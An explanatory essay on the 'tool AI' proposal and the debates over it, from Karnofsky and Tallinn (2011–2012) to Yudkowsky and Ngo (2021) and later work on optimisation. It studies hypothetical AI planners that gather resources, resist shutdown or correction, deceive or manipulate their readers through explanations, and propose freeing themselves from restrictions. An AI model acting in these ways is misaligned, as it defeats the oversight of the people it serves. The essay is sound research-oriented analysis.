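# Tool AI and the safety of human-plus-tool systems

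## Tool AI and the problem it was meant to avoid

Tool AI is a proposal for getting the benefits of very capable artificial intelligence without letting it act on the world. A tool AI returns information, predictions or plans to a person and does nothing further with them. The person decides what to do next. An AI agent, by contrast, chooses actions and carries them out to bring about some outcome, as a driverless taxi does when it takes a passenger across town. The proposal is that people who fear powerful agents should build powerful tools. (The phrase "tool use", common in descriptions of current AI products, means something else: an agent calling other software, such as a search engine, in the course of its work.)

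LessWrong, the online forum where much of the early argument took place, credits the term "tool AI" to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a research nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known writer, held that advanced AI would be catastrophic unless its builders first worked out how to give it the right goals. Karnofsky objected, in part, that nobody had explained why advanced AI needed goals at all.

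### The danger in choosing by results

The institute's fear starts with consequentialism, which here means selecting outputs by their expected effects on the world, not the ethical theory of the same name. A traveller chooses this way if she leaves home at six because she has worked out that leaving later would make her miss the train, but not if she leaves at six out of habit.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that the same intermediate steps are useful for many different goals. Someone saving for a house and someone saving for a year abroad would both like more money and would hate to lose their jobs. For an AI, the corresponding steps are acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, because more computing power helps with almost any objective and an AI that has been switched off can't pursue its objective.

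Put together, these two ideas give the consequentialism problem. Its premises are roughly these:

1. The jobs that would make a powerful AI worth having are hard, and doing them means searching a huge number of possible courses of action and picking one by its predicted outcome.
2. For most outcomes that anyone might specify, the courses that score best include gathering resources and preventing interference.
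3. Nobody knows how to write a specification that covers everything people care about, and the search gives no weight to whatever the specification omits.
4. A stronger search finds more of these high-scoring but harmful courses, including ones that people never thought to forbid.

If all four claims hold, anything that selects powerfully for outcomes will tend to favour harmful means and resist correction, even without malice. All four are disputable, especially the first, because much useful work may not need open-ended search.

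The Singularity Institute's answer was "Friendly AI", the idea that an agent with the right goals is safe however powerful it is. Karnofsky thought this close to hopeless. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he imagined that the institute had built an enormously powerful AI and had a formal argument that its goals were safe, vetted by 100 of the most intelligent and relevantly experienced people alive. He still gave a catastrophic outcome more than a 90% chance. He admitted that he had no tight argument for this. His main intuition was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and switching on such an agent would stake everything on an untested theory. If anything, he trusted agents less than the institute did, and he looked to tools because he doubted that any theory of goals could make an agent safe.

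### The exchange with Tallinn

He had worked out the idea a year earlier, in a phone call and emails with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. When GiveWell (2011) interviewed the institute's representatives, they named Tallinn as one of their two most impressive supporters and said he had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas without finding one. The interviewer replied that talking to Tallinn might push him toward changing his mind. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) spoke on 10 May 2011 and continued by email until 24 June.

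On the phone Karnofsky asked why a computer that can calculate the results of different possible actions should not simply report them. Tallinn answered that calculating is itself an action and can have side effects. A powerful system working on a hard question might turn the whole planet into "computronium", matter rearranged to serve as computing hardware, to find the answer or check it. Three days later Karnofsky sent a two-line program to show what he had in mind. It computes a prediction from a data set and a hypothetical action, then prints the prediction, without acquiring hardware or rewriting any code.

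The Google Maps comparison followed on 15 May. A user of Google Maps enters a destination, and the program returns directions, along with a map that shows what following them would involve. A user who dislikes the route can insist on a particular road, or notice that the destination was wrong and enter another. The program does not drive the car. Karnofsky pictured an AI that would do the same for any goal whatever. (His own sample goal, a little alarmingly, was to become powerful.)

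By 18 May he had a fuller sketch. One function works out what the user wants and turns it into a scoring rule, $U$. Another predicts the outcome of an action $A$ from a fixed body of data, $D$. The program runs through all the possible actions, scores each predicted outcome and keeps the best:

$$A^* = \arg\max_{A}\; U(\text{predict}(A, D))$$

Then it reports $A^*$, broken into its components, with predictions for different times and assumptions. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function had to exceed what people and computers could already do. He asked Tallinn which part worried him.

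Tallinn picked the prediction function, and later called it a rug that hid all the potential problems. His criticism seems right but incomplete. A function that can foresee the effects of any action in any domain must contain most of what makes a general intelligence powerful, and the sketch leaves open how it would work. Karnofsky replied that people predict the consequences of actions all the time without performing them. He expected programmers to copy the human method and run it on better hardware.

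Tallinn also objected that, however the predictor works, anyone could attach a short "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for the best next step and carries it out. In his example, the program queries the tool for which data packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky conceded that adding such a loop would probably, though not definitely, turn the tool into a dangerous agent.

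He also made the larger concession that even with no loop attached, the tool would be enormously dangerous, because "it would help its user get whatever that user wanted". A greedy owner could have it design superweapons and then take control of the world. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user, particularly one willing to accept checks and balances from other people. The original claim was therefore that a tool would add no hostile purposes of its own, and nobody in the exchange claimed that it would be harmless.

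The two did not reach agreement. Tallinn restated Karnofsky's position as at least 99% confidence that three claims would all be true: the first general AI would be a tool of this kind, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to create a different kind of AI. He put his own probability for all three below 10% simply because there were three of them, and probably below 1% once he weighed the other evidence. Karnofsky said that this was not exactly his position but might be close enough for their purposes. A forum post about the exchange, *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, quotes his view that their disagreements had more to do with philosophy, and with guesses about how people would use such an AI, than with computer science.

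### Report or execute

In the 2012 critique Karnofsky boiled the program down to two steps and set the tool beside the agent.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Using data D, calculate which action A would maximise parameter P | Summarise the calculation for the user: what A is, what it would probably lead to on the way, which other actions also score well |
| Agent | Using data D, calculate which action A would maximise parameter P | Execute A |

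Much of the proposal's appeal is that the agent and the tool share the same first step, so a team that can build the agent only needs to write a different second step to make the tool. Karnofsky believed that practically all existing software could be adapted this way. For example, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson spoke its answers on the television show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily display its top candidates with a score for each. Karnofsky also had an intuition, though not a highly confident one, that intelligence in general consists of considering possible actions and scoring them before performing any. If so, a tool version should exist for any AI whose programmers can separate scoring actions from performing them.

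Google Maps shows that software can find a plan without carrying it out, but it searches only over roads. An AI that searched over every kind of action would find plans of a kind that Google Maps never has to rank, such as seizing a power station. We can learn little about those plans from the good record of route planners.

The LessWrong post *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* asked what separates, at the level of the machine, a tool ordered to reach a goal from an agent programmed with the same goal. On Karnofsky's account, they differ at step 2, and the difference is more than the tool's inability to carry out actions itself. The parameter P ranks actions that someone might take, not things the program might display. Google Maps, for example, shows the route with the best score rather than whichever picture would have the best effect on the driver. For this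 reason, Karnofsky saw no cause to expect deception from a tool, and called it a category error to describe such a program as wanting anything. If the program chose its displays for their effects on the reader, it would be an agent that acted only through what it displayed.

Karnofsky had already met several replies in conversation, and *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post that reprints this part of the critique, includes his answers:

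- Scoring options well may require more data, and going out to collect data is a kind of action. Karnofsky would hold the data set fixed, perhaps with a few safe, pre-approved ways of adding to it. If more data would help, the program could say so and explain why. People could then drop steps of the review, one domain at a time, as those steps proved reliable.
- A powerful AI will probably come from a program that rewrites its own code, and such a process will end in an agent. Karnofsky doubted both halves. The process could stop after a set number of rounds and yield a new tool, and any software capable of that much self-improvement would probably already be a very useful tool.
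- People will build agents anyway, to outrun their rivals. Karnofsky thought this called for security measures against reckless builders; the writer Gwern Branwen later made incentives of this kind the centre of his case against tool AI.

The answer about data is a partial concession, because each review step that people drop makes the tool slightly more like an agent, and Karnofsky expected them to drop some.

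### Tools and oracles

The institute's supporters already called an AI that only answers questions an "oracle". The term describes the system's output but doesn't specify how it works inside. Similarly, people who call a telephone helpline get only answers and don't learn what the person on the line wants. In his emails, Tallinn cited a classification from a forthcoming book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that listed oracles alongside "genies", which fulfil wishes, and "sovereigns", which have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world.

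Karnofsky objected that writing on oracles kept assuming the oracle was an agent. In the version he met most often, the oracle is a dangerous mind in a box with a utility function (a score for outcomes that it acts to raise), and its keepers hope to control it by coercion. The obvious worry is that it will trick them or talk its way out. In a second version, the designers give the oracle a utility function that leaves it "wishing" to answer helpfully, and getting that function right may be as hard as building a Friendly agent. Karnofsky's tool had no overall drive, so it needed neither confinement nor a friendly utility function. It might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no motive to mislead.

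Karnofsky had some grounds for the charge. As he pointed out, Stephen Omohundro defines an artificial intelligence as something with goals that it pursues by acting in the world, which excludes tools by definition. Omohundro's definition comes from a 2008 paper that the institute's supporters often recommended to Karnofsky. Yudkowsky had offered more of an argument in his essay "Dreams of Friendliness", where he wrote that an AI needs goals to decide how to think, because picking good answers out of all the possible ones is already a powerful form of optimisation. Karnofsky found this vague and gave ordinary software as a counterexample. Yudkowsky replied at length later in 2012, arguing chiefly that safe mathematics for a tool is not much easier to write than safe mathematics for an agent.

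Still, tools and oracles are hard to tell apart from outside. Karnofsky himself had told Tallinn in 2011 that he thought of his Google Maps AI as "a form of Oracle". If two systems both print answers on a screen, calling them tools does not tell us whether one of them has a drive behind its answers. Tallinn had argued that either the imagined system was safe only because it fell well short of human ability at something crucial, such as programming or predicting people, or it was really an oracle and looked safe because they were picturing it working on narrow problems.

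Karnofsky later became less confident in the tool AI approach. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a 2016 retrospective for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell, he cited two developments in AI research. With reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, it seemed that an effective agent might be much easier to build than an effective tool. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, made it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its conclusions, which he had counted on being able to do. He had also noticed that AI researchers were not making his argument, and this lowered his estimate of its importance. He still thought the approach had some potential, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

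Even a feasible tool may not avoid the consequentialism problem. The problem's four premises concern how a system finds and selects a plan, and none concerns carrying it out. Karnofsky's tool selects its plan exactly as the agent does, so the danger may already be in the plan it displays. Even if removing execution does remove the danger, adding a person could bring it back. The plan changes nothing until somebody follows it, but then the person and the tool have together performed both of the agent's steps, selecting the plan and carrying it out.

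## Whether the danger lies in the plan or in carrying it out

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher and the more hopeful of the two, argued over a version of Karnofsky's proposal in an online conversation hosted by MIRI and moderated by MIRI's Nate Soares. Ngo asked Yudkowsky to imagine a system that makes far better plans than any person but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked where the extra safety would come from. If a superintelligent system designed a nanomachine, a device with parts the size of molecules, it could send the necessary DNA sequences straight to a laboratory, or someone could read them off a screen and retype them into an email. Yudkowsky saw no obvious difference in safety between the two.

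The example is persuasive partly because the typist does nothing except type. Someone who understood the sequences might refuse to send them. Yudkowsky also asked readers not to present any of his replies to Ngo as his main argument, since he picks his points to suit the doubts of whoever he is talking to. Still, his replies belong to a longer argument that several people have made in pieces, and it runs roughly like this:

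1. A plan that reliably achieves something hard must include ways of getting past whatever obstacles turn up.
2. Most of the plans that would achieve it also do things that people would hate, such as seizing resources.
3. A search that ranks plans by their chance of success is therefore likely to return a plan that people would hate.
4. A plan has much the same effects whether a machine or a person carries it out.

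If all four hold, removing the machine's ability to act leaves most of the danger in place. A plan that nobody follows does no harm, so "the danger is in the plan" has to mean that the plan will cause harm no matter who carries it out.

### Plans that overcome interference

A few days after the conversation, Soares tried to state the first premise without relying on facts about AI. In notes published with the Ngo and Yudkowsky transcript, he imagined a plan for founding a Silicon Valley company. Most such plans wouldn't work, but he supposed that this one would make its owner rich and admired almost every time, whatever competitors did. It would then have to contain instructions for spotting and dealing with competitors, perhaps including superhuman methods for finding their psychological weak points. Soares thought such a plan would be scary "regardless of its source", even if it came from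 a machine with no goals.

Yudkowsky had made a similar point with a malfunctioning time machine, which emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. The machine has no mind, but its outputs are dangerous because killing the people who might switch it off would lead to more paperclips.

Soares also explained why an effective plan should have this character. He thought GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could not write a working plan for saving the world, because the steps would ignore circumstances or undo one another. The simplest example of steps undoing one another is a plan to trade five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges, which loses an orange. Following Yudkowsky, Soares compared a plan whose steps all work together to a laser, whose light waves line up to keep the beam narrow. The mathematics that rules out self-defeating trades does not limit what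 goal the plan serves.

He then stretched the analogy. To hit a small and distant target in all conditions, a plan must refocus the beam in fog and redirect it when it hits a mirror. People who switch the AI off are like fog, because they scatter the beam, and people who change its aims are like mirrors. The builders want a plan that overcomes every disturbance except those two, which Soares thought was a very unnatural thing to ask for. Yudkowsky called it a good analogy. He added that people at a workshop had spent several days trying to describe a system that would let users shut it down without steering them into doing so, and that every proposal had failed.

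The workshop is weak evidence about tools, since its participants were trying to describe an agent. The danger of a written plan depends largely on how it deals with obstacles. A plan for a mountaineering expedition may list responses to storms, illness and broken equipment, but include no instruction to resist if the sponsor cancels the trip. But an instruction to find and remove any obstacle would also apply to the sponsor, unless the author wrote in an exception. Planners are more likely to use general instructions like this for harder goals, because nobody can list every obstacle in advance.

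Soares pressed this point in a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Raymond Arnold's dialogue based on a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Even chess has too many possible games for anyone to write a complete plan beforehand. Another commenter searched records of real games for an opening with predictable replies, but after six moves the prepared line matched only about 20% of the games. A plan for biological research would have to include what to conclude from every possible result of every experiment.

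Soares therefore expected one of four results from an oracle asked for a hard plan: it finds nothing, runs out of time and memory, outputs instructions to run a reasoning system that adapts as it goes, or gives only one step at a time, with people coming back after each step for the next. He considered the oracle useless in the first two cases. In the other two, something is choosing actions in light of the results, and he held that the builders would have to align it, meaning make it pursue what they want. He allowed that a cure for cancer might not need any of this, since an enormous amount of fast trial and error might be enough.

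A tool that people consult after each step gives them regular chances to stop. The laser analogy leaves this out. People can abandon a written plan unless its earlier steps have already made that difficult.

Another comment on Arnold's dialogue questioned the assumption that a capable planner keeps the same goal throughout. Someone who spends five minutes cleaning the kitchen probably does, but someone who looks for a new job may want something different by the time they find one. People are good planners by any non-human standard, yet their goals shift with experience and with what others tell them. A trained AI might be similar. The commenter raised this as a question rather than a prediction, but it does weaken the inference that an AI skilled at planning will resist correction.

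### Counting the plans that work

In Arnold's dialogue, Wentworth imagines a list of all the possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He argues that most of the plausible ones involve acquiring resources, and that most ways of acquiring resources are unfriendly to human values. This is because an instruction to pursue an outcome and gather whatever helps takes little information to specify, whereas a full description of what people care about takes a lot. He expects reasonable plans to be far rarer than many people assume. He thinks they picture an oracle that offers 100 plans, perhaps half of them reasonable.

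Some invented numbers show what this would mean. Suppose that there are $2^{100}$ possible plans, that $2^{40}$ of them would succeed, and that $2^{20}$ of the successful ones are acceptable. If a generator picks a successful plan at random, the chance that people would find it acceptable is

$$\frac{2^{20}}{2^{40}} = 2^{-20} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Someone who asks this generator for 100 plans has about one chance in 10,000 of getting at least one acceptable plan. To have an even chance of getting one, they would need to read about 727,000 plans, which at an hour each would take 83 years of continuous reading.

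Making the generator better at finding plans that succeed doesn't improve these odds. Each bit of information halves the number of remaining plans, so narrowing $2^{100}$ plans down to one that works takes 60 bits, and narrowing them down to one that works and is acceptable takes 80. A test of whether a plan works can supply only 60 of those 80 bits, so the other 20 have to come from information about what people find acceptable.

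Nobody has counted real plans, and it isn't clear how anyone could. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012), a reply to Karnofsky, describes what a superintelligent tool might list if someone asked it to prevent human suffering. The list starts with killing everyone by engineered plague, then by nuclear weapons, then by nanobots, and goes on to ways of lobotomising everyone. Armstrong warns that the nice solutions might not appear at all. But the list is long partly because he lists each weapon separately. If he had divided the cures as finely, by drug, dose and hospital, there would have been many of them too.

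Wentworth's appeal to description length avoids some of this trouble, because trivial variations no longer count for much. But length depends on the language used. "Run a clinical trial" is short in any language that has a phrase for clinical trials, and the phrase implies many rules about consent and safety that nobody has to spell out.

Karnofsky's program returns the highest-scoring plan rather than a random one, so the proportion of acceptable plans matters only if acceptable and unacceptable plans score about equally well. If harmful means raise the chance of success, the top plan will be harmful no matter how many acceptable plans score below it. If they lower it, the top plan may be acceptable even when only one plan in a million is. For a planner of ordinary ability, harmful means often do lower the chance of success because they provoke opposition. Someone who seizes a power station,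 for example, soon has to deal with the police. The second premise becomes more plausible as the planner gets better at overcoming such opposition.

### How the generator draws its plans

Most strings of 100 letters are gibberish, but a language model trained on English produces English. Similarly, a plan generator trained on human plans will produce plans like the ones people write. Human plans for curing a disease involve laboratories and trials, and hardly ever involve taking over the electricity supply.

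The example can take account of this with one more number. Let $w$ be how many times likelier the generator is to produce any particular acceptable plan than any particular unacceptable one, counting only plans that succeed. Then

$$\frac{\text{chance of an acceptable plan}}{\text{chance of an unacceptable plan}} = \frac{w \times 2^{20}}{2^{40} - 2^{20}} \approx \frac{w}{2^{20}}$$

| Weight $w$ | Share of successful plans that are acceptable |
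|---|---|
| 1 (random draw) | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| $2^{10}$ (about 1,000) | about 1 in 1,000 |
| $2^{20}$ (about 1 million) | about half |
| $2^{27}$ (about 134 million) | more than 99% |

A weight of 134 million is far smaller than the factor by which language models favour a sensible sentence over a scramble of the same letters. So the one-in-a-million figure comes from the assumption of a random draw, and a different way of drawing from the same set of possible plans can raise it to near certainty.

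Human plans for unsolved problems mostly don't work, which is why the problems remain unsolved. Suppose a generator picks uniformly at random from $2^{30}$ human-looking plans, of which $2^{10}$ would succeed, and half of the successful plans are acceptable. Only about one draw in a million succeeds. Developers with a reliable test of success could keep drawing until a plan passed. That plan would have an even chance of being acceptable, because testing for success doesn't change the proportion of acceptable plans among the successful ones.

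If developers reward the generator whenever its plans work, every kind of successful plan becomes more likely, including kinds that no person would have written. As the generator moves away from its human examples, $w$ may fall toward 1, or below 1 if harmful means work better. Today's language models are first trained to imitate human text and then rewarded for results. How far the second stage undoes the first is an empirical question.

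Ngo was relying on something like a favourable $w$ when he suggested that training might tilt a planner just above human ability towards spending 99% of its time on the actual problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system that designs nanomachines and spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal, and that the fraction would have to be so small that the system never finished the thought. In the example, even a weight of $2^{27}$ lets through about one unacceptable plan in 129, and whether that is tolerable depends on how bad the plan is and whether anyone catches it. Yudkowsky added that he was describing what the first workable training methods would produce by default, and he didn't think a safer planner was impossible in principle.

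People can also supply the missing information by judging plans. A comment on Arnold's dialogue asked why it should matter whether good plans make up 1% of the total or 0.00000001%. In bits, these are 7 and 33, and the commenter saw no difference in kind. Developers could train a model to imitate human judgments of plans and then let that model guide the search. Another commenter objected that if people need ten hours to judge each plan, and only one plan in $10^8$ is good, the first good example will take about 100,000 years to turn up. (The objector seems to have overlooked the percent sign. At the rate in the original question, one in $10^{10}$, it would take more like 11 million.)

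The first commenter answered that people can compare two bad plans and reward the one that comes closer, as researchers had done when they taught a simulated figure to do a backflip. The same commenter also guessed that 33 bits was much too optimistic, and that the real requirement was somewhere between 1,000 and 100,000. The objector was not convinced. It is easy to tell whether a self-driving car has had an accident and hard to build one that never has any. My sense of this exchange, if a judgment is in order, favours neither side completely: 

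comparisons do give a search some direction, but only where people can tell which of two plans is closer to being acceptable.

### Whether the search takes account of its reader

The fourth premise, that it matters little who carries out the plan, holds only if that person, like the typist, doesn't understand the plan well enough to reject it. In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky argued that a powerful tool would push its users toward the typist's position. Suppose the tool predicts that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. People may be unable to confirm even that the protein will fold into the predicted shape. Asking for an explanation may not help, because the full explanation may be too large to follow. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, bases a pawn move on a tree of billions of possible continuations.

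After a dozen answers that they had to take on faith, Yudkowsky expected, the users would want the program to favour plans they could understand. The program would then need a way of scoring explanations, and each obvious candidate goes wrong:

- **Accuracy of the user's beliefs.** A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program predicts that the patient will soon die, the patient despairs and commits suicide, and the prediction comes true. The disease is gone and the cure cost nothing.
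- **Goodness of the result.** The program may report something false whenever believing it would lead the user to a better outcome.

Armstrong found the same difficulty in summaries. The raw form of an effective plan might be a long sequence of computer commands, so people would judge it by the program's summary. If the program scores summaries by whether people in the future would agree that the summaries were good, a plan to rewire everyone's brain until they agree gets the highest score. Armstrong concluded that the rule for summaries plays the same role as an agent's goal and is about as hard to write.

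In all these cases the program chooses its words for their effect on the reader. A tool doesn't have to work like that. There are two different things that it could score:

$$\text{score}_1(A) = U(\text{what happens if someone carries out } A)$$

$$\text{score}_2(A) = U(\text{what happens if the program displays } A)$$

Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception from a tool because his sketch uses $\text{score}_1$. Suppose someone asks a new planner, just for fun, how to make as many paperclips as possible. The plan it displays would produce a great many paperclips if someone followed it, but there is no reason to expect that the program also chose the plan for its power to get the reader to make paperclips.

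One of Armstrong's examples shows how much the choice of score matters. He imagines a plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. An agent could simply start. A tool, he argues, couldn't even propose this plan, because people would stop after a death or two and the plan would fail. A tool can therefore propose only plans that people can't stop once they have begun, or won't want to stop until it is too late. This follows under $\text{score}_2$. Under $\text{score}_1$, if plans are scored on the assumption that someone completes every step, the murderous plan can score highest and appear on the screen, but the reader is much better off because the murders are plainly visible.

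The two scores are harder to keep separate than they look. A plan for building a bridge depends on workers turning up. A program that can predict whether they will turn up can also predict whether they will walk out halfway, and it will then give higher scores to plans that keep them working. If the person reading the plan will also direct the work, the program is taking its reader into account. To prevent this, the designers would have to make the program assume that people will follow the plan to the end, but it would then misjudge any plan that depends on their enthusiasm.

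Feedback can also turn one score into the other. If users reject plans they dislike and developers retrain the system on those decisions, the system will come to produce plans that win approval. Ngo predicted that Yudkowsky would raise this point. Yudkowsky agreed that selecting plans because people press "approve" is still selecting by consequences. But he added that even a system without this fault would output plans that lead to high-scoring outcomes when people follow them, and that this was enough to make it consequentialist. He and Ngo were partly talking about different things. A plan can be aimed at an outcome even if the program that found it has no aims, and a motive to deceive would come from the program's own aims.

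Ngo tried to isolate the difference with a planner that works only on hypothetical situations. Given a goal and a description of a situation that nobody is in, it returns a plan. Yudkowsky accepted that the idea was coherent and said that such a planner would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He argued that training a system on hypothetical cases might not produce one that cares only about hypothetical cases, and that an output that would kill or corrupt its operators in an imaginary world might do the same to real ones. He added that anyone could feed in a description of the actual world, and the planner would then be solving the real problem with no change to its internals. When Soares pointed out that such a planner still only describes plans, Yudkowsky answered, much as Tallinn had answered Karnofsky, that it was one line of code away from carrying them out.

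The concession means that Yudkowsky thought what a planner optimises makes some difference. In 2012 he had also written that sending plans through a human changes the risk to some degree, and that he had not got far in working out precisely what this gains. He and Ngo disagreed about how large the difference is.

One of Armstrong's worries applies even under $\text{score}_1$. A superintelligent tool is one of the resources its users have, and most hard projects would go better with its help. High-scoring plans will therefore tend to involve consulting it constantly, building another AI with particular goals, or freeing it from its restrictions. Armstrong thought this would happen even if the AI had no preferences of its own. These suggestions might look quite sensible, unlike his murderous plan.

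### Search in a simplified model of the world

Route planners don't have these problems. The main reason is that they can consider only sequences of roads, not that a person does the driving. A route planner stores the world as a network of junctions and roads, with a weight, such as travel time, for each road. It may search this network with a method such as A*, which explores the most promising partial routes first to avoid checking every route. Bribing the traffic police would get some drivers home sooner, but a bribe isn't a sequence of roads, so more computing power wouldn't bring the program any closer to suggesting one.

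In terms of the counting example, the designers have removed almost all the harmful plans before the search begins, so a stronger search only finds better routes. The program can still make mistakes, such as sending a driver down a flooded road that its map shows as dry. But those mistakes come from errors in the map, and a stronger search doesn't make them more likely in the way it would if harmful plans scored well.

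This also explains why a chess program can be safe even when it carries out its own moves. A comment on Arnold's dialogue compared such a program with a general AI. The chess program works only with positions on a board, and its programmers can say exactly what winning means there. A general AI that knew about the outside world might find that the surest way to beat a grandmaster was to have someone lobotomise him before the match. The commenter proposed that people could safely skip checking a program's suggestions only if the modelled world is small enough for them to state their goal in it completely and the program cannot infer that a larger world exists.

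These conditions concern what the search can consider, so both tools and agents can meet or fail them. A chess program that plays its own moves meets them, but a tool that only prints plans for ending human suffering does not.

Designers could extend the approach somewhat beyond maps and board games. A comment on *Tools versus agents* described an AI that only proves theorems. It receives a set of axioms, a statement to prove or disprove, its own source code and a description of an idealised computer. Its score is $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of computing steps it takes to reach a correct answer. After each problem the operators restore it to its original state, so it can't carry knowledge from one run to the next. The commenter argued that it would be safe even if it improved its own code, because nothing in its inputs would let it work out what our world is like.

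Another commenter replied that such a system would be of limited use until someone gave it more knowledge. The commenter said it could solve engineering problems if it knew some physics, and could become very dangerous if it had detailed knowledge of the Earth and of human beings. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed an intermediate case, an AI that is superhuman at designing nanomachines but not at understanding or manipulating people. Yudkowsky answered, "Perhaps, but not by default". He didn't know how to build one, and he thought a system that could do both would be easier to build.

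For many of the jobs people most want to hand over, the simplified model would have to leave out the things the job is about. A planner for founding a company, for example, has to predict customers, rivals and employees. Because the user who reads the plan is also a person, a program that can predict all the others will be able to predict the user too, unless its designers find a way to prevent it.

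## Treating a person and a tool as one goal-directed system

In the 2012 discussion of Karnofsky's proposal on LessWrong, one commenter thought the distinction between tools and agents was irrelevant and compared two efficient systems. S1 consists of a tool and a person who uses it to achieve some goal, G. S2 is an agent that achieves G without a person. The commenter agreed that the tool in S1 is not an agent, but saw no reason to prefer S1 to S2, because what matters is whether G is worth achieving. For example, a tenant whose landlord evicts her on a program's advice is no better off than one evicted by a program acting alone.

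Another commenter gave two reasons to prefer S1. The person probably already has a morality, thanks to evolution, so nobody has to solve the very hard problem of formalizing one. And if almost everyone has the tool, its users can keep one another in check. A further reply pointed out that someone with a dangerous tool still thinks at human speed, eventually dies, and can't rewrite their own mind without limit.

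The first commenter accepted that a person brings evolved morality and that many people could share the tool, but thought human morality so unreliable that, if it was the best available, it would be better to build neither system. The second replied that humanity isn't that bad. Both agreed with the second commenter's main, narrower point that using a person avoids the question of whether the programmers coded what they meant.

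S1 and S2 look equivalent partly because the comparison stipulates that both achieve G. A landlord who wants an empty building by Friday may change his mind when the program advises him to cut off the heating in January. If he does, he and the program no longer achieve G, and the comparison no longer covers them. The reply about morality therefore concerns how often a person who sets out to achieve G goes through with it, which the comparison leaves out by assuming success.

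Describing the person and the tool as one system also tends to merge three questions:

1. Does the pair steer the world toward an outcome?
2. Whose goal is that outcome?
3. Which part of the pair selects the actions that bring it about?

In a goal-directed system, the part that selects the actions can be different from the part whose goal they serve. For example, when an assistant books his employer's flights to Paris, the two of them reliably get her there. He selects the flights, but going to Paris is her goal.

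### Whether the pair steers

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to end up in one of a small set of target configurations. It does this from anywhere in a larger set of starting points, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it along the way. Applying the definition doesn't require finding an agent first. A ball in a valley is an optimising system because it rolls back to the bottom after a push. A satellite stays in a different orbit after a push instead of returning to its original one, so it doesn't meet the definition.

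Flint gives the example of a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone sneaks in at night and removes a few walls, this only delays the builders. The blueprint is also part of the system, and if someone redrew it overnight, the builders would build a different house. A written plan can therefore determine a system's outcome without doing any of the work.

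For example, a woman might be driving to a hospital in an unfamiliar town, using a route planner on her phone. The target is that her car is at the hospital.

- **The phone alone.** On the kitchen table it displays a route, and if somebody carries it across town it displays a new one. It keeps its own screen up to date, but the car stays in the garage.
- **The driver alone.** She goes round roadworks, asks for directions and recovers from wrong turns, so she qualifies. If she starts far enough away, she may get lost and give up.
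- **The two together.** They reach the hospital from more places and after more mishaps. The pair has a larger basin of attraction than she has by herself.

The pair also has new weaknesses, such as a flat battery. Flint finds the same trade-off when he adds a robot to the ball in the valley. The robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it, but one wrong bit in the robot's code may disable it or make it carry the ball to the top. He calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change would give it a different target and leave it just as effective. A mistyped postcode retargets the driver and her phone if she follows the directions without thinking, but not if she notices that she is heading out to sea.

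The driver and her phone do steer as a pair, and they steer better together than either does alone. But Flint's definition is easy to meet. A tree is also an optimising system, since it keeps growing after someone cuts off a branch. A critical review of the essay argues that the definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. If we ignore learning, the reviewer says, we have to put pandemics in the same category as dangerous AI, because bacteria optimise for infection. The driver and her phone also meet the stricter standard that requires learning, at least for towns on the map.

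Flint is less helpful on which part does the selecting. Daniel Filan asks whether a man's liver is an optimiser that works toward a high bank balance, since he can't earn money without it. Flint answers that the question wrongly assumes that some part must be doing the optimising. He compares it to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

This answer seems too quick for a person and a tool. We can often tell the parts of a system apart by asking how altering each one would affect the system's target. A man's liver and a driver's route planner are both necessary parts. But a small change to the liver won't make the man save for a boat instead of a house, while a small change to the route planner can send the driver to another town.

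### The work and the engine

A commenter on the published conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky distinguished outcome pumps from consequentialists. An outcome pump is anything that is effective at bringing about some outcome, however it works inside. A consequentialist in the structural sense has selected actions by their expected consequences, either in its own reasoning or somewhere in its history. A competent consequentialist is an outcome pump. The commenter read MIRI as making the more substantial claim that outcome pumps are also consequentialists, and gave fires and black holes as counterexamples. Perhaps the claim covers only pumps that someone could aim at a different target, which rules out black holes.

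Yudkowsky replied that he would rather forget the structural definition and talk only about powerful outcome pumps. He wanted people to "understand the work before understanding the engines". Another reader suspected that physicists had done the reverse, developing the concept of work from a lot of concrete thinking about particular engines.

Karnofsky's tool AI proposal concerns how a system works, because it separates the search from the decision to act. If we compare only what the systems achieve, S1 and S2 are the same by definition, since both achieve G. To find out whether this division of labour makes any difference, we have to look at how the person and the tool produce their results.

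*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives an experimental test of how a system produces its behavior. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule that turns what it observes into what it does, if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe reduces the flow effectively, but it isn't an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

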